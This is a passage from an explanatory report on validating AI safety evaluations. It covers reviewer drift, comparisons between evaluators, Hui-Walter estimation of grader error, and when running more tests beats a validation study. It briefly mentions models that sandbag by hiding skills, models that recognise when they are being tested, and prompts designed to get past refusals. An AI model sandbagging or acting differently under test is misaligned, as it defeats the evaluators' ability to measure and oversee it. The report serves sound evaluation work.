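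On the overall index, reviewer B scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batches and reviewers together explained 16.2%. The raw average showed almost no trend over the five months, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. B's arrival had hidden most of this improvement, because B scored 43% of the interviews in the last complete batch, which by itself would lower the average by about 0.34 standard deviations.

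B was much harsher than A about delays (by 1.40 standard deviations) but about equally strict on whether the video froze. B also reported critical failures in fewer interviews, 2.0% compared with A's 5.0%. Because the differences varied in this way, subtracting one number from all of B's scores would not have solved the problem. The two differed most on criteria that required a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

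The adjustment shows how the agent changed, but not which reviewer was right. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the data would look the same as if the agent had improved. Support tickets offer some independent evidence of improvement, since tickets about interviews fell about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems. But the mix of job applicants also changed, which could explain part of the trend.

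Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. Let D be the smallest change that matters, P₀ the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and q the variance that unrecorded changes add each week. The evaluation stays informative for about

(D² − P₀) / q weeks

With D equal to the largest change they saw after a software update, the answer was about five weeks. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. Since D is squared, a firm that needed to notice a change half as large would have a quarter of that time, or less than nine days.

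The recommended practice is to send some of every batch to two reviewers and to have at least one reviewer work on all of the batches. The same advice applies to AI graders, and a new version of a grader counts as a new reviewer.

### What to hold fixed

Evaluators should change one thing at a time if they want to find the cause of a difference in their results, as in the cybersecurity exercise, but they should each use their own methods if they want to learn how much results vary in real practice.

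| | To find a cause | To measure real practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same version, host and settings | Same version and host |
| Question and definition of success | Same | Same |
| Time and compute | Same | Same maximum, spent as each evaluator chooses |
| Prompts and tools | Same, except for the one under study | Each evaluator's own |
| Grading | Same | Each evaluator's own, then a shared grader |

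Keeping the model the same is hard. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance because one host has compressed it to save memory. A company can also update a model without changing its name. The guidance tells evaluators to record the version, the host, the exact code and all settings.

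It also says that scoring should always be the same, while prompts may vary if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. That is sensible for comparing models, but in a comparison of evaluators, using a single grader from the start would hide one of the ways they differ.

Evaluators can separate differences in grading from differences in elicitation by scoring each other's transcripts. Suppose evaluators A and B test the same model, report success rates of 30% and 52%, and then exchange transcripts.

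| | Graded by A | Graded by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's transcripts | 30% | 33% |
| B's transcripts | 48% | 52% |

Using B's transcripts instead of A's raises the score by 18 or 19 points, depending on the grader, while using B's grader instead of A's raises it by 3 or 4. Most of the 22-point gap therefore comes from how the evaluators ran the model, and further work on the grading rules would not close it.

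### Whether any AI scheme requires comparisons

Clause 7.7.2 of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires accredited laboratories to take part in proficiency tests, other interlaboratory comparisons or both, as Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026) explains. Where no proficiency scheme exists, a laboratory must document a justified alternative, according to Micro Precision. An existing statistical standard, ISO 13528, covers both measurements and qualitative results, so it could apply to AI tests that report a score and to those that report only whether a capability is present.

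No AI-specific standard or accreditation scheme appears to require evaluators to compare their results. The closest is Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) calls the first of its kind in Asia. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, has accredited several firms for technical competence, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing. These criteria may keep out incompetent firms, but competent firms can still get different results, as the three institutes did in 2024.

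The network's voluntary 2026 guidance advises evaluators to check early results against those published by the developer or others, and to investigate large discrepancies. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says evaluations should be reproducible. Publishing enough detail for others to repeat a test is useful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will repeat it.

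### When a comparison is the cheaper choice

Comparing evaluators takes the least extra work when two of them, such as a developer and a government institute, are already testing the same model, because they need only exchange results and transcripts. The 2024 pilot involved weekly meetings over about two months and uncovered a 6-point error. By contrast, supporting a claim of 90% sensitivity takes at least 29 models whose capabilities are already known.

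Comparing reviewers within one team takes even less work. If each reviewer had scored the same 20 interviews, the comparison would have had about an 80% chance of revealing a gap as large as the one between A and B, given the spread of scores in Zhang and Esposito's data.

Comparing evaluators costs more if the second one has to run an expensive agent test from the beginning. Secrecy can also make comparison harder. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material about weapons and hacking. Evaluators of the most dangerous capabilities might therefore need a trusted organiser who can see everyone's transcripts.

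Comparing evaluators is a good first check if the team suspects a bug, an unusual prompt or a change in how strictly people grade. It is a poor choice if the main worry is a problem that all the evaluators share, such as eliciting too little from the model, using the same faulty tasks, or testing a model that recognises when it is being tested. Choosing participants with different tools and graders makes some shared errors less likely. Including a model whose capability is already known helps more, because the organiser can then check results against a value that doesn't depend on what the participants report.

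## When more tests are the better purchase

Validation takes money, time and expertise that a team could use for more testing. Sometimes more testing is the better choice, and a few small checks can usually show when it is.

### No validation result would change the decision

To check whether a validation study could matter, the team can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of danger after a pass, once with the highest plausible error rates and once with the lowest. If both probabilities fall on the same side of the release threshold, the study can't change the decision.

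An extra run may still be worth doing. In the release example with a 10% starting probability of danger, learning the sensitivity is worth nothing, but a second independent run is worth 1.1 units because it might detect a danger that the first run missed.

The check is only as reliable as the range of error rates it uses. In AuditBench, the investigators' average success rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had built the altered models. A team that has never measured its test's sensitivity therefore has little reason to rule out a low one.

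### Runs are cheap and their errors are scattered

Suppose a test detects dangerous models in 70% of runs on average. If it has a 70% chance of detecting each model on every run, three runs will all miss a given model only 2.7% of the time. But if it always detects seven models in ten and never detects the other three, three runs will miss 30% of models, the same as one run.

To find out whether the errors are mostly scattered or mostly shared across runs, the team can run the test ten times on each of a few models that other evidence shows to be dangerous. About seven detections on each model would mean the errors are scattered, while ten on some models and none on others would mean they are shared. Models identified by this test aren't suitable, because choosing from them would leave out any model the test always misses.

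If no such models are available, repeated runs on the new model give a partial answer. A mixture of flags and passes shows that at least some errors vary between runs. Identical results show little, since the test could be consistently right or wrong.

Extra runs also produce extra false alarms. If each run has a specificity of 95% and errors are independent, ten runs have a 40% chance of flagging a harmless model at least once. A team that does many runs therefore needs a way to check each flag, such as having an expert read the transcript.

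### An important hazard has no test

Validating a test does not help find dangers the test was never meant to detect. Mougan and colleagues note that the three hacking tests they discuss all leave out some kinds of attack, including cryptanalysis, or code-breaking.

Suppose a team estimates a 12% chance that a model is dangerous because of its general hacking skill, which the team tests, and a separate 10% chance that it is dangerous because of its cryptanalysis skill, which the team doesn't test. Validating the hacking test could not justify release, because even a perfect test would leave a 10% risk after a pass, above the 9.1% threshold in the release example.

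A crude cryptanalysis test could justify release. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, a pass would reduce the risk from cryptanalysis to 5.5%. If the hacking test had a sensitivity of 90% and the same specificity, the combined risk after passing both would be 6.9%. The cryptanalysis test would need a sensitivity of only about 28%, so the team could reasonably use it before measuring its error rates precisely.

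To look for gaps like this, the team can list the ways the model could cause serious harm and write down which test would detect each one. The list will have gaps too, so it helps to include a test with a broad target. In Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer, reviewers' overall impression of a pre-release version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 over several weeks, while scores on the nine groups of specific criteria barely changed. One general question detected a problem that the detailed checklist missed, although nearly all of those scores came from a single reviewer.

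### What an imperfect test can establish

Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far. An imperfect test can still support limited claims, and a team can calculate which ones before it runs the test.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful responses. Let p be the rate in an unacceptable model, and suppose an acceptable model has half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

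[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a p of 1%, the result is 0.07, so a clean test reduces the odds by a factor of nearly 14. With a p of 0.1%, the result is 0.77, so a clean test reduces the odds by only about 23%.

How large a reduction the team needs depends on its losses and starting beliefs. Kaur's rule is that the odds must be multiplied by no more than

1 / (loss ratio × starting odds)

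In the release example, a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless restriction, and the starting odds of danger are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the target is 0.4. The next table gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach it, along with Kaur's figures for a tenfold reduction.

| Harm rate in an unacceptable model | To reach 0.4 | To reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 182 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,832 | 4,602 |
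| 0.01% | 18,325 | 46,049 |

Running more prompts is worthwhile if the team is worried about fairly common failures, but it soon becomes impractical for very rare ones. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and concludes that teams should use other kinds of evidence for such dangers.

Kaur defines the harm rate by the scoring rule, so a clean result puts an upper bound on how often the grader would flag responses to similar prompts, even if nobody has validated the grader. A claim about how often the model causes harm also requires knowing the grader's sensitivity and having evidence that the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most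 of the real queries were ordinary, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

If the team can reproduce a harmful response and an expert confirms that it is dangerous, that single response also shows that the model can produce dangerous output, whatever the test's sensitivity. Unvalidated tests can therefore be very useful to a team that wants to find problems rather than show that there are none.

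Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive attacks, in which an expert tries many approaches and learns from each response. One good campaign of this kind can be worth more than several repetitions of a poor one. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of 9. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns reduce those odds by a factor of only 7.6.

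The two success rates in this calculation are the campaign's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Kaur says that measuring sensitivity requires a model known to have the capability, and that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. So the argument for limited claims still depends on validation when the claim is that a failed attack shows the model is safe.

### Safe known cases are unavailable

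For some hazards, a team can't safely obtain cases with known answers. A model with a proven ability to help people make biological weapons would be dangerous to create and store, and nobody can ethically carry out an attack plan to see if it works.

The team should first ask whether it can use a harmless substitute for the dangerous ability. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, the sandbagging models hid ordinary skills, so the researchers didn't have to create a dangerous ability to test whether evaluators could find a hidden one. If no substitute exists, the team can sometimes estimate the error rates of several tests by comparing their results.

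The standard method comes from the statisticians Hui and Walter. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains it by counting unknown quantities and observed frequencies. Suppose graders X and Y each score 2,000 responses to ordinary prompts and 2,000 to prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

| Verdicts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
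|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 121 | 565 |
| Only X flags | 219 | 335 |
| Only Y flags | 109 | 185 |
| Neither flags | 1,551 | 915 |

The ordinary prompts alone aren't enough to determine the graders' error rates. There are five unknowns (the true rate of compliance and each grader's sensitivity and specificity) but only three independent counts, because the four counts must add up to 2,000.

Different explanations can therefore fit the data exactly. The true rate could be 10%, if X has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and Y has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. It could also be 32%, if neither grader raises false alarms but X catches only 53% of compliant responses and Y only 36%.

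The adversarial prompts add three more frequencies but only one more unknown, their own rate of compliance, so there are now six frequencies and six unknowns. If neither grader raised false alarms, the share of Y's flags that X also raised would equal X's sensitivity. That share is 53% for ordinary prompts and 75% for adversarial ones, so the second explanation fails if X's sensitivity is the same for both. The first explanation fits both columns if the compliance rate for adversarial prompts is 50%.

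In symbols, with T as the true rate in a group, the probability that both graders flag a response is

T × Se(X) × Se(Y) + (1 − T) × [1 − Sp(X)] × [1 − Sp(Y)]

The other frequencies have similar formulas, and a computer can solve them together. They also have a mirror-image solution, in which flagged responses count as harmless and unflagged ones as compliant. The team can rule it out by assuming that both graders flag compliant responses more often than harmless ones.

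Three tests on one group also provide enough information, with seven unknowns and seven frequencies. Four tests give nine unknowns and 15 frequencies, which leaves some information for checking the assumptions.

### What Hui-Walter assumes

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the method. The two groups must have different true rates, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent once the true answer is fixed.

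The first condition is fairly easy to meet, but Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the rates are similar. The second is harder to meet. In the example, responses to adversarial prompts might be subtler than responses to ordinary ones, and so harder to grade.

Allowing a test's error rates to differ between groups takes much more data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. The trial would need about 40,000 samples if the test worked equally well in both groups, and about 80,000 to estimate each group's error rates separately. The paper generally prefers the larger trial because wrongly assuming equal error rates would bias the results in both groups.

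The third assumption, conditional independence, fails if the tests tend to miss the same cases. Suppose two graders, X and Y, each catch 70% of compliant responses and never flag a non-compliant one. If their misses are independent, the responses Y catches are a fair sample for measuring X, and X will catch 70% of them. If both graders miss the same subtle responses, Y catches only the easier ones, so X will catch more than 70% of those and seem better than it is. The table shows the results when 10% of responses are compliant.

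| Correlation between misses | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 7% |

Both errors are dangerous because they make the graders look more accurate and the model look safer than they are. The wrong estimates also fit the observed frequencies perfectly, so collecting more responses would only make the team more confident in them. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI graders, since it is close to the average Kohli measured.

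Adding tests makes it possible to look for shared errors, but the usual checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests in 504 situations, with two of the tests tending to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. Three standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified the correct pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two about 50% to 65% of the time.

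It helps to know in advance which tests share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that models with the correct dependencies between tests gave much better estimates than models that assumed independence. When the dependencies were unknown, the results were reasonable in simple cases, but the calculations often failed to converge in complex ones. Doctors can sometimes predict shared errors from biology, for example when two tests detect related antibodies. AI teams could similarly guess that graders from the same model family share errors.

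Hui-Walter is more useful for validating graders, which can score thousands of responses, than whole tests, which have to be run on many different models. Suppose a team has 20 models, half of them dangerous, and two tests that never raise false alarms. If test B has a sensitivity of 70%, it will catch about seven of the ten dangerous models, and the estimate of test A's sensitivity will depend on those seven. Ten models of known capability would provide more information, and the tests wouldn't have to be independent.

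### Repeating one test or using different ones

A team that runs more tests must decide whether to repeat the one it has or use a different one. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed that agreement between different tests is not always stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of the same test. Most people would expect it to be stronger, an idea philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis.

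In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one report from each of two instruments if

(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½

This requires both a and r to be below one half. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and r and a are both 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that the instruments test the hypothesis directly.

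| | One report | Two reports, same instrument | Two reports, different instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is true | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| A given instrument is reliable | 38% | 76% | 46% |

Two positive reports in a row from the same instrument greatly increase trust in it, because an unreliable instrument would rarely give both by chance. This added trust can outweigh the advantage of using independent instruments.

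The result applies to AI tests mainly when they flag a model. A broken test for hacking skill would usually detect nothing, so a is low for a flag and high for a pass. If a is 0.9 for a pass and r is still 0.2, two passes from one test multiply the odds that the model is harmless by 1.3, while passes from two different tests multiply them by 1.6. Different tests are therefore the better choice for a team deciding whether to trust a pass.

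Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable instruments are often biased, not random. A biased instrument gives the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the test adds nothing. In the example, a second report from the same instrument would leave the probability at 69%, while one from a different instrument would still raise it to 84%. Some AI graders behave more like this, including Im's, which nearly always repeated its verdicts even when they were wrong.

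Claveau's change restored the thesis for comparisons between fully independent and fully dependent instruments, but problems remained for partly independent ones. In a later reply, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier note that these problems arose only if an instrument was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. They then considered what each test measures and found that the thesis can also fail with more trustworthy instruments.

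In one of their examples, an instrument is 75% likely to be reliable, and a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report leaves it at 79% if it is about the same prediction, but lowers it to 67% if it is about a different prediction of the hypothesis. Each prediction has only a 33% chance of coming true even if the hypothesis is correct, so positive reports on two of them make it more likely that the instrument is biased towards positive reports. An AI test that gives positive results for several rare abilities in one model could deserve the same suspicion.

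More variety still helped in most of the cases they considered, and they conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes stress that whether it holds depends on how one models unreliability. Their full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), points out that in both earlier models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. In their own model, reliable instruments make some random errors, and biased ones don't always give the same answer.

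Repeating an existing test will help an AI team if the test's errors are random. If the test might have a consistent fault, the team should use another test with different tools, tasks and graders.

### Weighing information against burden

Regulators also have to decide how much testing to require. Under European Union law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, and Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to AI evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about a risk. It is necessary if any less burdensome evaluation would be less informative. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides. Burden includes money, computing time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

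They recommend testing in stages. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap hacking test in which the model is told where the flaw is. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the regulator could then require BountyBench, which is closer to real security work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to cost the most. This is a good argument for buying more tests only when earlier results justify them.

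The first test in such a sequence is also the one most worth validating. If a pass ends the process, later tests cannot correct a miss. If the first test catches 80% of dangerous models and the second catches 90% of those, the sequence catches 72%, and improving the second test can raise that to at most 80%.

Deciding what is necessary also requires some validation. A regulator can't show that a cheap test is as informative as an expensive one without evidence about how often each is wrong. Mougan and colleagues call for research on how to make such comparisons and accept that they will still require some judgement.

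### The team can't fix the problems it already knows about

Neither more tests nor better-validated ones will help much if a team cannot act on the results. Zhang and Esposito's study of the AI interviewer suggests how this can happen. Between March and August 2026, reviewers delivered new findings about every two weeks, but the firm changed the version in use only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell.

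Zhang and Esposito think this pattern suggests that the bottleneck was repairs rather than information. They acknowledge that the firm may instead have deliberately combined many fixes into a few releases. The firm's records don't show which explanation is right, because none of the code changes refers to an evaluation finding.

A simple example shows how the value of information depends on the capacity for repairs. Exactly one of two components has a fault that will cost 10 units, and each is equally likely to have it. A repair costs 1 unit.

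| Repairs the team can make | Expected gain without testing | Expected gain with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The test is most valuable when the team can make only one repair and needs to choose the right one, and it has no value if the team can't make any repairs.

A team can check for this problem by recording when it confirms and fixes each finding. If serious findings go unfixed for months and the list keeps growing, the next dollar should probably go to engineers. The team still needs some testing to check the repairs. After the interviewer's April update, its overall score improved but critical failures became more common, although a fault in the recording system may explain some of them.

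This bottleneck matters less when a team is deciding whether to release a new model, because the team can delay the release if a result is bad.

### Repairing or replacing a bad test

If a team already knows what is wrong with a test, it may not need to measure the error rate before fixing it. In the joint exercise on hacking tests, one task failed every time because the agent couldn't download a file it needed. More runs would have repeated the failure, and a validation study would have measured a fault that was already obvious from the transcripts.

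Repairing a test can be worth more than knowing exactly how sensitive it is. In the release example, learning the test's sensitivity exactly is worth 2.8 units, while a repair that guaranteed a sensitivity of 0.9 would be worth 5.6. A repair with only a 50% chance of fixing a poor test would still be worth 2.6, even if the team couldn't tell whether it had worked.

It therefore makes sense to read some transcripts and fix obvious faults before starting a validation study. Otherwise, the team may use up the few models whose capabilities are already known on a version of the test that it is about to change.

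A team should replace a test rather than repair it if the test flags harmless models almost as often as dangerous ones, or if its tasks don't measure the danger in question.

### Choosing what to buy

| Situation | How to check | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Every plausible error rate leads to the same decision | Put the extreme values into Bayes' rule | More runs, if they could change the decision |
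| Runs are cheap and their errors vary | Repeat the test on a few models known to be dangerous | More runs |
| A serious hazard has no test | Match each route to harm with a test | A new test, even a crude one |
| No safe known cases exist | Look for a harmless substitute | Different tests, with Hui-Walter if there are enough cases |
| Serious findings are waiting for repairs | Record how long each one takes to fix | Engineering work |
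| The test has an obvious fault | Read the transcripts | Repair or replacement, then validation |
| The decision depends on an unknown error rate, and runs may share errors | Compare the value of a study with its cost | A validation study |
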